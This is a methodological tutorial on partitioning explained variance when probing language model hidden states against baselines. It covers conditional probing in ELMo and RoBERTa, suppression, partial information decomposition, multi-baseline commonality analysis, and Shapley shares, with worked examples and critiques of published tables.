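The gain also depends on the fixed variance. If each probe could also fit the variance of its distribution, the gain would be ½ log(2.4 / 1.8), or 0.144 nats. This equals −½ log(1 − partial R²), where the partial R-squared is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. A log-loss gain from such probes therefore corresponds to the partial R-squared rather than the unique share.

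### What conditioning changed in ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and Liang's linear probes identified parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. This left open whether the first layer represents parts of speech better or whether the word's identity is easier to read there, since that layer is closer to the input. To answer this question, Hewitt and colleagues gave every probe the word's input embedding, which removes any advantage the first layer has in identifying the word.

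The experiment used two models: ELMo, which has two layers above its embeddings, and RoBERTa-base, a transformer with twelve. It covered five properties, which were coarse parts of speech (17 tags), fine-grained English parts of speech, the grammatical relation between a word and the word that governs it, named entities, and sentence sentiment. The probes were linear and converted their outputs into probabilities. For sentiment, they received the average of the sentence's word vectors. The baseline was each model's own embedding layer, which gives a word the same vector in any context.

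The table gives the gain over the embedding layer in bits. Each ELMo cell runs from layer 1 to layer 2, and each RoBERTa cell runs from layer 4 to layer 12, except for sentiment, which starts at layer 7, where it peaks. The RoBERTa gains are calculated from the log-losses Hewitt and colleagues list for each probe.

| Property | ELMo, subtraction | ELMo, conditional | RoBERTa, subtraction | RoBERTa, conditional |
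|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.219 → 0.175 | 0.226 → 0.219 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.21 → 0.20 | 0.212 → 0.162 | 0.219 → 0.213 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 → 0.81 | 1.00 → 0.87 | 0.841 → 0.722 | 0.873 → 0.784 |
| Named entities | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.224 → 0.200 | 0.227 → 0.206 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 → 0.13 | 0.17 → 0.13 | 0.181 → 0.060 | 0.188 → 0.076 |

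For coarse parts of speech in ELMo, conditioning halves the drop between the layers, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. The first layer is still slightly ahead, so easier access to word identity explains only part of its advantage.

The contrast is sharper in RoBERTa. The part-of-speech gain measured by subtraction falls by a fifth in the later layers, but the conditional gain falls by only 3 percent. The difference between the two columns is the baseline's unique share, which grows from 0.007 bits at layer 4 to 0.044 at layer 12. A linear probe on the last layer can no longer read some of the part-of-speech information in the input embedding, but it can still read the information that depends on context.

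Conditioning made the layers somewhat more alike for grammatical relations. For named entities and sentiment it changed nothing of substance.

Differences of about 0.01 bits in this table deserve little weight. ELMo's first layer appears to add 0.18 bits about sentiment by subtraction but 0.17 conditionally. In the population, the subtraction value cannot exceed the conditional one, so the estimation error here must be at least 0.01 bits. Sentiment also has fewer test cases, because it has one label per sentence instead of one per word. The part-of-speech result is more secure because it appears with both sets of tags and in both models. However, it dates from 2021 and covers only two older and much smaller models, so later layers of current language models may not behave the same way.

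### Targets that are categories

R-squared does not apply directly to a target such as part of speech, whose labels have no numerical order. The closest equivalent of unique R-squared is the gain in log-loss, which is the baseline's average log-loss on held-out data minus the joint model's. The gain is in bits if the logarithms are base 2. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls this common scale the key strength of V-information because it allows comparisons across different inputs and tasks.

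Dividing a gain in bits by the log-loss of a guess from the label frequencies turns it into a share. For a single model, the share is 1 − (log-loss of the probe / log-loss of the guess), which is known as McFadden's R-squared. The unique share is the joint model's value minus the baseline's. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* scales its gains in a similar way. English part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits, so BERT's gain of 0.16 bits over fastText is 4.4 percent of that entropy.

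Many studies report the gain in accuracy instead. Accuracy is easier to understand, but it measures only whether the most probable label is correct. If adding the hidden states raises the probability of the correct label from 0.55 to 0.95 for every sentence in a two-way task, accuracy stays at 100 percent but log-loss falls by 0.79 bits per sentence. Which layer is best can also depend on the measure. In the RoBERTa experiment, the joint sentiment probe had its highest accuracy at layers 5 and 6 (87.5 percent) but its lowest log-loss at layer 7, where accuracy was 86.9 percent.

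Log-loss also has a drawback in that it heavily penalizes confident errors, so a poorly fitted joint model's log-loss can worsen even as its accuracy rises. Reporting both measures guards against this, with log-loss used to measure the unique contribution.

AUC is a common metric for yes-or-no targets. It depends only on how a classifier ranks the examples, so it too is unaffected by changes in confidence that don't change the ranking. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, use it to measure a conditional gain for error detection in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their baseline combines five kinds of information, including the wording of the answer, token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, and the prompt.

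In one task, the models had to supply identifiers from cybersecurity catalogs, and an answer counted as an error if it contained a nonexistent identifier. Adding the hidden states raised AUC by 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.0289 and 0.0596. Hidden states alone detected errors better in the identifier task than on the multiple-choice questions, even though adding them raised AUC less.

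Unlike the joint model in conditional probing, theirs receives a single score from a probe trained on the hidden states alone, rather than the hidden states themselves. This keeps the comparison simple, but underestimates the value of hidden states that are informative only in combination with the baseline.

The gains for identifiers are small partly because there was little room for improvement. For Qwen, a classifier given only the identifiers reached an AUC of 0.983, so more information could have raised it by at most 0.017. Garg therefore divides the conditional gain by the headroom, the gap between what can be predicted from the restricted inputs and from the full input.

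## What does shared variance mean, and why can it be negative?

In the first example, the two cues score 0.40, the hidden states 0.50 and the joint model 0.55, so 0.35 of the variance is shared. Either set can predict this part without the other. The shared variance doesn't show whether the layers count positive words, work out what the sentence means, or track another property correlated with both.

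### One partition, three explanations

Suppose the rating T, the positive-word count B and a direction H in the hidden states all correlate at 0.6 with one another. A regression of T on either B or H alone has an R-squared of 0.36, and a regression on both has an R-squared of 0.45. B and H then each have a unique share of 0.09, and the remaining 0.27 is shared. Very different language models could produce these numbers.

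The direction could copy the baseline feature and add another crude cue. For example, it could equal 0.6 times the positive-word count plus 0.8 times the number of exclamation marks (both standardized), where exclamation marks correlate at 0.3 with the readers' ratings and not at all with the count. Alternatively, the direction could track how positive the sentence's meaning is. If positivity correlates at 0.775 with the direction, the ratings and the positive-word count, and nothing else connects the three, each pair correlates at 0.775², or about 0.6. Finally, the direction could track only the topic. If the collection mixes holiday reviews with complaint letters, the topic could also correlate at 0.775 with all three variables and produce the same correlations between pairs.

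The R-squared of a linear regression depends only on the correlations, so collecting more sentences of the same kind would not help to choose between these explanations. The same problem arises in statistics with mediation (one variable affects another through a third) and confounding (a third variable affects both). *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) points out that the two are statistically identical and can be distinguished only on conceptual grounds.

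Shen and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their work on language models. Their method controls for correlated features such as word identity and grammatical category, but it is observational, so it can't establish causal structure.

Shared variance can leave it unclear which features explain the data. *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models* used fMRI to compare three sets of image features as predictors of activity in brain areas that respond to scenes: the strength of edges and textures at different scales and orientations (Fourier power), the distance to the main objects, and the kinds of object present. Most of the variance that any one set explained was shared by all three. Only object categories explained any variance uniquely, yet the paper concluded that "any or all" of the three accounts remained plausible.

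The features behind this overlap correlated across sets at only 0.11 on average. In a simulation with the same images, the three sets still had unique shares when the simulated brain responses weighted the features partly at random. But the sets shared most of their variance when the simulation used the weights estimated from the real scans, which were high for the features that correlated across sets. A correlation between the baseline and the hidden states therefore produces much shared variance only if the overlapping part also predicts the target. For example, a probe may recover sentence length perfectly from the hidden states, but if length is unrelated to the ratings, that overlap adds no shared variance.

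### Neither set owns the shared part

Researchers can choose to assign the shared variance to the baseline because it is the simpler explanation. Studies do this implicitly when they enter the baseline first and report only what the hidden states add. Like residualization, the order of entry changes only which predictor gets the credit, not the total R-squared, as *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model* (2020) demonstrates.

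If we credit all shared variance to the baseline, we can overlook a direction that represents the target perfectly. Suppose the number of positive words in a sentence determines its rating exactly, so the baseline has an R-squared of 1. A direction that represents the rating perfectly also has an R-squared of 1, but its unique share is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as that of a direction of random numbers. The R-squared of each direction alone separates these two cases (1 and 0), but it doesn't separate a perfect representation of the rating from a copy of the word count. A unique share of zero means that the hidden states add nothing to this baseline on these sentences, but it is not evidence that the model fails to represent the target.

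The opposite mistake is to attribute the shared variance to the language model, as a paper does when it reports a probe's full score as the degree to which the model represents the target. The scene study has a counterexample in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. The object-category regression had large weights there for fruit and vegetables, but according to the study, V1 is unlikely to represent fruit. Only Fourier power explained unique variance in V1, which is known to respond to it, so the categories probably predicted V1 activity because they correlate with Fourier power. This interpretation relies on prior knowledge about V1, and we rarely have such knowledge about a direction in a language model.

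A study can be accurate without assigning the shared variance to either the baseline or the hidden states. In the first example, the hidden states account for 0.15 of the variance if we assign the overlap to the baseline and 0.50 if we assign it to the hidden states. Reporting both numbers shows the reader how much the result depends on that choice. Shapley shares split the overlap by a fixed rule and give a single number in between, but the rule is a convention, so the split is not a finding about the model.

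### Suppression

If shared variance were literally an overlap between two areas, as in a Venn diagram, it could not be negative. In fact, it can be negative even with unlimited data, quite apart from estimation error. Suppose the rating correlates at 0.6 with the positive-word count and at 0 with the direction H, and the count correlates at 0.5 with H. The two equations for the joint model's weights are then:

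b₁ + 0.5b₂ = 0.6

0.5b₁ + b₂ = 0

The solution is b₁ = 0.8 and b₂ = −0.4, which gives:

R²(B,H) = 0.8 × 0.6 + (−0.4) × 0 = 0.48

unique H = 0.48 − 0.36 = 0.12

unique B = 0.48 − 0 = 0.48

shared = 0.36 + 0 − 0.48 = −0.12

The direction predicts nothing by itself, but adding it raises the R-squared from 0.36 to 0.48. Suppose H tracks sentence length. Longer sentences tend to contain more positive words, so part of the variation in the count reflects length, which is unrelated to the rating. The joint model predicts 0.8 × (B − 0.5H), which is roughly the number of positive words relative to length. Three positive words are stronger evidence of a high rating in a six-word sentence than in a sixty-word one. Subtracting 0.5H removes a quarter of the count's variance and leaves its covariance with the rating at 0.6, so the squared correlation rises from 0.36 to 0.36 / 0.75 = 0.48.

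Statisticians call H a suppressor. *Synergy, suppression and immorality* (2015) defines a suppressor as a variable that has little or no correlation with the target but adds to the predictive power of another variable. The "immorality" in the title is a causal-graph term for two unconnected causes of the same effect, as in the example, where positivity and length both raise the number of positive words. Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, explains the gain in predictive power by treating the suppressor as information about why the other predictor has its value.

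A positive unique share therefore doesn't show that H predicts T. In this example, researchers could correctly report that the hidden-state direction explains 12 percent of the variance in sentiment ratings beyond what word counts explain, even though the direction contains only sentence length. Residualization doesn't reveal the problem, because the residual H − 0.5B still correlates with the rating at about −0.35, entirely because of the subtracted count.

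Reporting R²(H) next to the unique share exposes suppression when H is a single direction. This is less useful for a full hidden state, which may contain both sentence length and sentiment. Its own R-squared can then be high even if some of its unique share comes from suppression. Adding the suspected suppressor to the baseline works better. If the baseline has both the count and the length, its R-squared is already 0.48, and the unique share of H falls to zero.

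For two single predictors, Barrett derives a formula that, with its sign reversed, gives the shared variance directly. Writing a for the correlation of T with B, c for that of T with H, and b for that of B with H:

shared = [2abc − (a² + c²)b²] / (1 − b²)

If B and H are uncorrelated, b is 0 and so is the shared variance. If the product abc is negative, the shared variance is negative. It can also be negative when all three correlations are positive. For example, with a = 0.6 and c = 0.2, it is negative once b exceeds 0.6.

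Some researchers use a looser criterion and diagnose suppression when a regression weight changes sign after they add the other predictor. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) examines whether the word "up" in a phrase with a verb still resembles the standalone preposition in a model's representations, using the phrase's frequency and predictability as predictors. In one condition, the estimated effect of frequency was negative without predictability in the regression, with 95.8 percent of the posterior probability below zero. With both predictors, the estimated effect was positive but not credibly different from zero. This is thin evidence for a reversal, although the algebra in the paper shows how one can arise.

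The predictors did not have to overlap strongly for this to happen. The paper reports a variance inflation factor of 1.10, which for two predictors means a correlation of about 0.30. At that correlation, the weaker predictor's weight changes sign if its correlation with the target is less than 30 percent of the stronger one's. By Barrett's formula, the shared variance becomes negative only when that percentage is below about 15. A changed sign in a table of weights is therefore a reason to calculate the partition, but it doesn't show that the shared variance is negative.

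### Redundancy and synergy

Negative shared variance suggests that the shared term mixes two things. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, separated them with a method now called partial information decomposition. They divide the information that two sources provide about a target into four parts. Two are the unique information of each source. Redundancy is information that either source provides alone, and synergy is information that only the combination provides. With I for mutual information:

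I(T; B) = unique B + redundancy

I(T; H) = unique H + redundancy

I(T; B,H) = unique B + unique H + redundancy + synergy

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the last gives:

shared = I(T; B) + I(T; H) − I(T; B,H) = redundancy − synergy

The shared term is negative when synergy exceeds redundancy. (Williams and Beer discuss the same quantity with the opposite sign, calling it interaction information.) The equations also show that "unique" has two meanings. Subtracting I(T; B) from the joint information gives H's unique information plus the synergy, so the unique share in variance partitioning includes what H contributes only in combination with B, as in the suppression example.

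The shared term may therefore be zero even when both are large. For example, restaurant reviews might have four equally common labels, each combining a topic (food or service) with a verdict (good or bad). In one hypothetical study, the baseline records the topic and the hidden states record the verdict. Each supplies one bit and together they supply two, so the shared term is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

In another study, both sets record the topic. The baseline also records whether the adjective is positive, and the hidden states also record whether the sentence contains a negation. All combinations are equally common. Since "not bad" is good and "not good" is bad, neither the adjective nor the negation reveals anything about the verdict alone. Each set again supplies one bit, and together they supply two if the joint probe is flexible enough to combine the adjective with the negation. The shared term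 is again 0, but here it is one bit of redundancy (the topic) minus one bit of synergy (the verdict). Subtracting scores therefore can't distinguish this study, where the sets overlap substantially, from the previous one, where they have nothing in common.

Partial information decomposition is meant to distinguish these studies, but it has four unknown parts and only three equations, so it also needs a definition of redundancy. Williams and Beer take each possible value of the target, calculate how much each source reduces the surprise at that value, keep the smaller amount, and average over the values. In the study where the baseline has the topic and the hidden states have the verdict, each source provides one bit about every label, so the smaller amount is always one bit. Their measure compares only the amounts, not whether the information is the same, so it reports one bit of redundancy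 between two sources that have no information in common.

Critics raised this objection soon after the method appeared. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches proposed since then, with no consensus on which is best. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) shows that the choice matters in practice by applying several measures to the same distribution. Four of them, including Williams and Beer's, assigned no unique information to either source. Two others gave zero redundancy, and another gave negative redundancy.

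Better measures can't fully settle the dispute, because some reasonable requirements for them contradict each other. One requirement, the identity axiom, implies that independent sources have no redundancy when the target lists their values, as in the topic-and-verdict study. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that with three or more sources, such as hidden states and two baselines, no measure can satisfy this axiom together with Williams and Beer's axioms and the requirement that no part be negative.

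Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved without using this contested axiom that no measure can carry three properties of ordinary information over to the decomposition together. The properties are that the parts are never negative, that relabelling the outcomes doesn't change them, and that redundancy about a pair of targets equals redundancy about one plus redundancy about the other given the first.

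Barrett's result for normally distributed variables is the most relevant to regression probes. In several of the proposed decompositions, redundancy depends only on how each source relates to the target, not on how the sources relate to each other. Barrett proved that for a single normally distributed target, all such decompositions set redundancy equal to the information from the weaker source. In the worked example, the count correlated with the rating at 0.6 and the direction at 0.5, so the direction is the weaker source. These decompositions treat all 0.144 nats of its information as redundant, which leaves it no unique information, and classify the 0.044 nats it adds to the count's information as synergy. The redundancy would stay at 0.144 nats even if the count and the direction were uncorrelated, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "redundancy".

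For a numerical target, subtracting R-squared values is still better than partial information decomposition, because it needs no disputed definition and avoids a distortion that Barrett found in Shannon information. If two uncorrelated predictors each correlate at 0.6 with the target, their R-squared values add up to 0.72, and the shared variance is zero. In nats, their shared term is −0.19, only because the logarithm turns equal reductions in variance into unequal amounts of information. Partial information decomposition is useful, though, because it can show that two sets of predictors are related even when their shared term is near zero.

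### Separating the baseline from the target

To choose between the explanations, a researcher needs sentences in which the baseline doesn't predict the target. For positive words and ratings, that means including many negative sentences with positive words ("a delightful way to waste an evening") and many positive sentences without them ("I couldn't put it down"). With enough of both, the number of positive words no longer predicts the rating, and partitioning the variance on the new sentences can show which of the two the direction tracks.

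The table uses the example in which everything correlated at 0.6 and gives the unique share of H on the original sentences and on two new collections. In both new collections, the count no longer correlates with the rating, the meaning or the topic, so a direction that tracks meaning or topic no longer correlates with the count either. The rating still correlates at 0.6 with such a direction and at 0.3 with exclamation marks. In the second new collection, the topic also no longer correlates with the rating.

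| What the direction tracks | Original sentences | Count unrelated to rating | Count and topic unrelated to rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words and exclamation marks | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| How positive the meaning is | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Topic | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0 |

Using sentences in which cue count and rating are uncorrelated exposes the direction that counts cues, but a direction that tracks topic still looks like one that tracks meaning unless topic and rating are also uncorrelated. A decorrelated set of sentences therefore rules out only the alternatives its designer thought of. The cue-counting direction also shows suppression in the middle column. Its R-squared on its own drops to 0.06, below its unique share of 0.09, because the count in H is now noise that the baseline helps remove.

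With a full hidden state, retraining the probe changes what the test measures. Testing the original probe on the new sentences shows which cues it learned to use. Training a probe on the new sentences shows whether the hidden states contain usable information about the target apart from the count. If the model represents positivity but the original probe relied on word counts because they were an easier way to predict the same ratings, the original probe can fail on the new sentences while a retrained one succeeds.

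The scene study recommends choosing natural examples that reduce the correlations between feature sets but keep each feature's natural range, for instance by sampling from a very large image database. A better sample can remove correlations that are accidents of sampling. In that study, 32 of the 62 images with fruit or vegetables were close-ups, so fruit and vegetables were correlated with short distances. Other correlations exist in the world, such as the one between distant scenes and the thin horizontal lines that horizons produce, and reducing these requires a deliberate search for exceptions.

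Matching examples on one summary of the baseline may not be enough. An earlier experiment on scene size had roughly equalized the total amount of fine detail across its control images. The scene study found that the differences in that experiment's main images were specific to certain orientations, so this control had probably not removed them all. With text, the equivalent mistake would be matching sentences on the number of positive words when the baseline also encodes which words they are. A direct check is to refit the baseline on the new collection and confirm that its held-out R-squared is close to zero.

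Artificial examples are easier to control, but effects found with them may not carry over to natural ones. Another group had used filtered images and simple shapes to argue that one of the scene areas responds to Fourier power independently of distance and category. With natural images, Fourier power explained no unique variance in that area. Either the correlations in the natural images hid a real effect, or the effect found with artificial images doesn't occur with natural ones. The available data were not enough to tell which. A probing study with hand-written sentences has the same problem, and can reduce it by also reporting the partition on naturally occurring sentences that don't follow the correlation.

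## How is a partition reported when there are several baselines?

Researchers often end up with several baselines after adding simple cues that they suspect explain their result. They can merge these baselines into one set or keep them separate in the partition. They must also choose which scores to report, and this choice alone can double the apparent contribution of the hidden states.

### Three sets, seven parts

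Suppose a study of the sentence ratings has two baselines. Set A contains surface features, such as sentence length and punctuation, and set B is a text embedding from a separate encoder. H is again the hidden states. A regression can include or leave out each set, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, one of them empty. The study therefore needs seven regressions, and a study with k sets needs 2^k − 1. Their held-out R-squared values are:

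| Predictors | R² |
|---|---|
| A | 0.20 |
| B | 0.35 |
| H | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.40 |
| A and H | 0.53 |
| B and H | 0.55 |
| A, B and H | 0.57 |

The partition also has seven parts, because explained variance can belong to one set, to a pair of sets or to all three. Leaving a set out of the joint model gives its unique share:

unique H = R²(A,B,H) − R²(A,B) = 0.57 − 0.40 = 0.17

unique B = R²(A,B,H) − R²(A,H) = 0.57 − 0.53 = 0.04

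unique A = R²(A,B,H) − R²(B,H) = 0.57 − 0.55 = 0.02

The parts that exactly two sets share take one more step. Adding H to B raises R-squared by 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.20. This gain contains everything that H supplies and B does not, so it is the sum of unique H and the part that H shares only with A. Subtracting unique H leaves the shared part, and the same reasoning gives the other two:

shared by A and H only = 0.20 − 0.17 = 0.03

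shared by B and H only = (0.53 − 0.20) − 0.17 = 0.16

shared by A and B only = (0.55 − 0.50) − 0.04 = 0.01

What remains of H's own R-squared is the part that all three share:

shared by A, B and H = 0.50 − 0.17 − 0.03 − 0.16 = 0.14

The seven parts add up to 0.57 and show which baseline accounts for the overlap with the hidden states. Of H's 0.50, 0.33 is shared with the baselines. This consists of 0.16 shared with the embedding alone, 0.03 with the surface features alone, and 0.14 with both.

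As with two sets, shared parts can be negative. *Emotion and expertise*, a study of how musically trained listeners perceive emotion in music, reports all seven parts for three musical cues, each with an interval and a percentage. Together the cues explain 83 percent of the variance in valence ratings, and two of the four shared parts are negative (−0.018 and −0.025). To show negative values in a diagram, *Representational structure of perceived food attributes in human occipitotemporal cortex* sizes each region by the part's absolute value, prints the sign and hatches the negative regions. It bases its conclusions mainly on the unique parts, because the sign of a shared part is hard to interpret when predictors are strongly correlated.

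Shared parts are also less precise than unique shares. A unique share is the difference between two scores, but a part shared by exactly two sets combines four scores and the three-way part combines all seven. If each score had an independent error of 0.01, the error would be about 0.014 for a unique share, 0.020 for a two-way part and 0.026 for the three-way part. A study with errors this large could not distinguish the 0.01 that only A and B share from zero. The real errors tend to be smaller, because errors in scores from the same test sentences usually go in the same direction.

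The number of regressions grows quickly, from 31 for five sets to 1,023 for ten. When a study tests every layer of a language model, only the regressions that include H change from layer to layer. For 32 layers, the three-set study therefore needs 3 + 4 × 32 = 131 regressions instead of 7 × 32 = 224.

A shorter form of the table gives only the unique shares and combines everything else into one remainder. This takes k + 1 regressions, the joint model plus one that leaves out each set in turn. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* uses it for five feature sets, with six joint regressions instead of 31. The short form is enough to test whether the hidden states add something, but it can't show which baseline overlaps with them.

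### Comparing with each baseline or with all of them

Given the seven scores, it is correct to say that the hidden states add 0.33 to the surface features, 0.20 to the text embedding, or 0.17 to both combined. A paper that used only the surface features as its baseline would report nearly twice the gain that remains when the baseline also includes the text embedding. The difference of 0.16 is the part that only the text embedding and the hidden states share.

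Many papers compare a probe with several baselines one at a time and report that it beats each of them. This is weaker evidence than a gain over all of them together. Suppose the number of positive words and the number of exclamation marks each correlate at 0.5 with the rating and not at all with each other. Each cue has an R-squared of 0.25, and the two together have 0.50. Suppose also that a direction in the hidden states is the sum of the two standardized cues. Its R-squared is 0.50, which is 0.25 higher than that of either cue. It also adds 0.25 to a model that contains one of the cues, but it adds nothing to a model that contains both. A study that tested the cues separately would report that the direction beats each one, even though the direction contains only those cues.

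The gain over all baselines together is usually the smallest of the three, but suppression can make it larger than the gain over one baseline alone. The sentence-length direction from the suppression example would add nothing to a baseline of exclamation marks if the marks are unrelated to length, but it would add to a baseline that also includes the number of positive words. Readers who see only the combined gain could miss that the result depends on one baseline, so the separate gains are worth reporting too.

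In *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2026) use a combined baseline. They predicted recordings from electrodes in the brain using the hidden states of speech models, and compared the hidden states with six families of features that describe sound, phonemes, grammar and meaning. Together, the features accounted for nearly all the variance that the early layers predicted and most of what the later layers predicted. Comparing one family at a time could not have shown this, because each family covers only part of what the speech models encode.

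### Order of entry

Some papers report a stepwise table, in which each row adds one set of predictors and gives the increase in R-squared. The increase depends on what is already in the regression. In the three-set example there are six possible orders:

| Order of entry | Credited to A | Credited to B | Credited to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, H | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| A, H, B | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
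| B, A, H | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| B, H, A | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| H, A, B | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| H, B, A | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.087 | 0.172 | 0.312 |

Every row adds up to 0.57, but the share assigned to the hidden states ranges from 0.17 to 0.50 depending on the order of entry. A set is assigned its unique share only when it enters last, so a stepwise table that ends with H gives the correct unique share for the hidden states but not for the baselines above it. In the order A, B, H, the embedding appears to contribute as much as the surface features (0.20 each), although the embedding predicts far more on its own.

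Automatic stepwise regression is riskier because the software chooses the order. If it always adds the set with the largest gain, H enters first here and is credited with all the variance it shares with the baselines. Amado, in *Partitioning Predicted Variance into Constituent Parts*, recommends commonality analysis instead because it covers every order, so the researcher doesn't need to choose one in advance. A fixed order makes sense when each baseline contains the one before it, as in Garg's baselines for Othello.

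### Shapley shares

The last row of the table averages each set's credit over all six orders. These averages are called Shapley shares, after Shapley's 1953 solution for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. Here the sets are the players and R-squared is the payoff. In *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026) trace how several fields rediscovered the same calculation. Its other names include LMG (after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who proposed it in 1980), averaging over orderings, and hierarchical partitioning. Dominance analysis extends the idea to other measures of fit.

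The seven parts give the same result more directly. Each set receives its unique share, half of every part it shares with one other set, and a third of the part that all three share:

Shapley H = 0.17 + 0.03/2 + 0.16/2 + 0.14/3 = 0.312

The Shapley shares of H, B and A add up to the joint R-squared, apart from rounding. This is convenient for a chart or a one-line summary, because unique shares leave part of the explained variance unassigned. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the measure of fit must be zero for a model without predictors, or the shares won't add up to the fit of the joint model. It must also never fall when predictors are added, or some shares may be negative. R-squared on the fitting data meets both conditions. Held-out R-squared can fall, so a Shapley share computed from it can be negative. For a yes-or-no target, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend McFadden's R-squared.

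The main objection is that splitting the 0.16 shared by B and H equally is only a convention. Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, compares the Shapley value with the proportionate value, another rule for dividing R-squared. *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (2020) gives a way to state the sampling error of a share, but an interval does not address the objection, because a different rule would give a different share from the same data.

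Shapley shares also depend on how researchers group the predictors. If the study merges its two baselines into one set, the share of the hidden states (H) rises from 0.312 to (0.50 + 0.17)/2 = 0.335. If it instead adds an exact copy of the text embedding as a fourth set, the share falls to 0.273, because the copy is credited with part of the variance that the embedding shares with H. Neither change alters the predictive information available, and the unique share of H stays at 0.17.

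Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, compare Shapley values with LOCO (leave out covariates), the increase in squared error after removing a predictor. LOCO equals the unique R-squared multiplied by the variance of the target. They argue that Shapley values are harder to interpret, take much more computation, and average over many regressions that nobody would use because they predict poorly. In the example, the hidden states have a Shapley value of 0.312, but the gain from adding them to a regression is 0.50, 0.33, 0.20 or 0.17, depending on which baselines the regression already includes.

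Verdinelli and Wasserman also reject the claim that Shapley values solve the problem of correlated predictors. If two predictors are identical but only one appears in the formula that generates the target, the other still gets half the credit. Unique shares mislead in the opposite direction, because both predictors get zero. They recommend a slightly modified LOCO, which divides the increase in error by the variance of the part of the predictor that the others can't predict. In a linear model, this equals the squared regression weight. In the earlier example with one direction and a word count, it is 0.053/0.75 = 0.071, or 0.267².

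For probing studies, the unique share is the better main result because it comes from comparing two actual regressions. A paper can also report a Shapley share if it includes the scores readers need to recalculate it.

### Two published tables

*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) partitions a language model's own features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number is a feature, and many features respond to a recognizable kind of text, such as words for emotions. Guo and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, used GPT-4 to sort its 16,384 features into five groups, and had people check a sample. They used the groups to predict fMRI scans of eight people listening to stories.

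| Features | R² alone | Unique R² | Share of the full model's R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.081 | 0.048 | 52% |
| Syntactic | 0.016 | 0.011 | 12% |
| Prediction-related | 0.008 | 0.006 | 7% |
| Lexical | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Other | 0.003 | 0.001 | 1% |
| Shared | | 0.026 | 28% |
| Full model | 0.092 | | |

The layout is a good one to follow. It puts each group's own R-squared next to its unique share and lists the shared variance in a separate row. The original table also gives a 95 percent interval for every unique share (0.036 to 0.060 for semantic features). Readers can see that semantic features alone explain nearly as much variance as the full model, and that other features could replace much of their contribution.

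It also lets readers check the numbers, and some of them are inconsistent. If semantic features uniquely explain 0.048, the other four groups must jointly explain 0.092 − 0.048 = 0.044, which is much more than the 0.027 their separate scores add up to. Suppression could produce this, but the paper also reports a regression on the non-semantic features alone, with a correlation of 0.189. Its square is 0.036, which implies a unique share of 0.056 for semantic features. That is still within the reported interval, and semantic features rank first either way.

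The R-squared column matches the squares of the average correlations (0.304² = 0.092, for instance). A squared correlation ignores errors in the scale and average level of the predictions, so it can exceed held-out R-squared as defined earlier. Guo and colleagues also give Shapley values, and credit semantic features with 65 percent of the total. However, their five values add up to 0.083 instead of 0.092, and the semantic value of 0.054 is only 59 percent of 0.092.

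The paper describes Shapley values as insensitive to the number of features in each group, but this is true only of the formula. The R-squared values that go into it usually rise with the number of features, and 41 percent of the features at this layer are semantic. The paper answers this concern better by comparing the semantic features, which reached a correlation of 0.285, with a random selection of the same number of features, which reached 0.198.

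All five groups come from the same hidden states, so the table shows which features of GPT-2 XL predict the scans, but not whether GPT-2 XL adds anything to a baseline from outside the model.

*From Exposure to Expectation* (Portillo López, 2026) uses outside baselines to test whether language models help predict the age at which Spanish-speaking children learn 225 nouns. The predictor is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word in its context. Surprisal comes from a model's output, not its hidden states, but the reporting problem is the same. The study has six measures of surprisal, one for each combination of three models and two kinds of context (a fixed sentence and real utterances to children).

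Every surprisal measure correlated with age of acquisition on its own (rank correlations of 0.14 to 0.31). The baseline of word frequency and word length had an R-squared of 0.375. Adding surprisal raised it by 0.000 to 0.011, depending on the measure. The largest gain had a p-value of 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

With six tests, one such result is not surprising. Portillo López therefore applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, and raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. The correction raised the p-value of 0.049 to 0.292, so no measure added significantly to the baseline. The same measure's regression weight also had the opposite sign to its correlation with age, which is another reason not to treat the gain as a finding.

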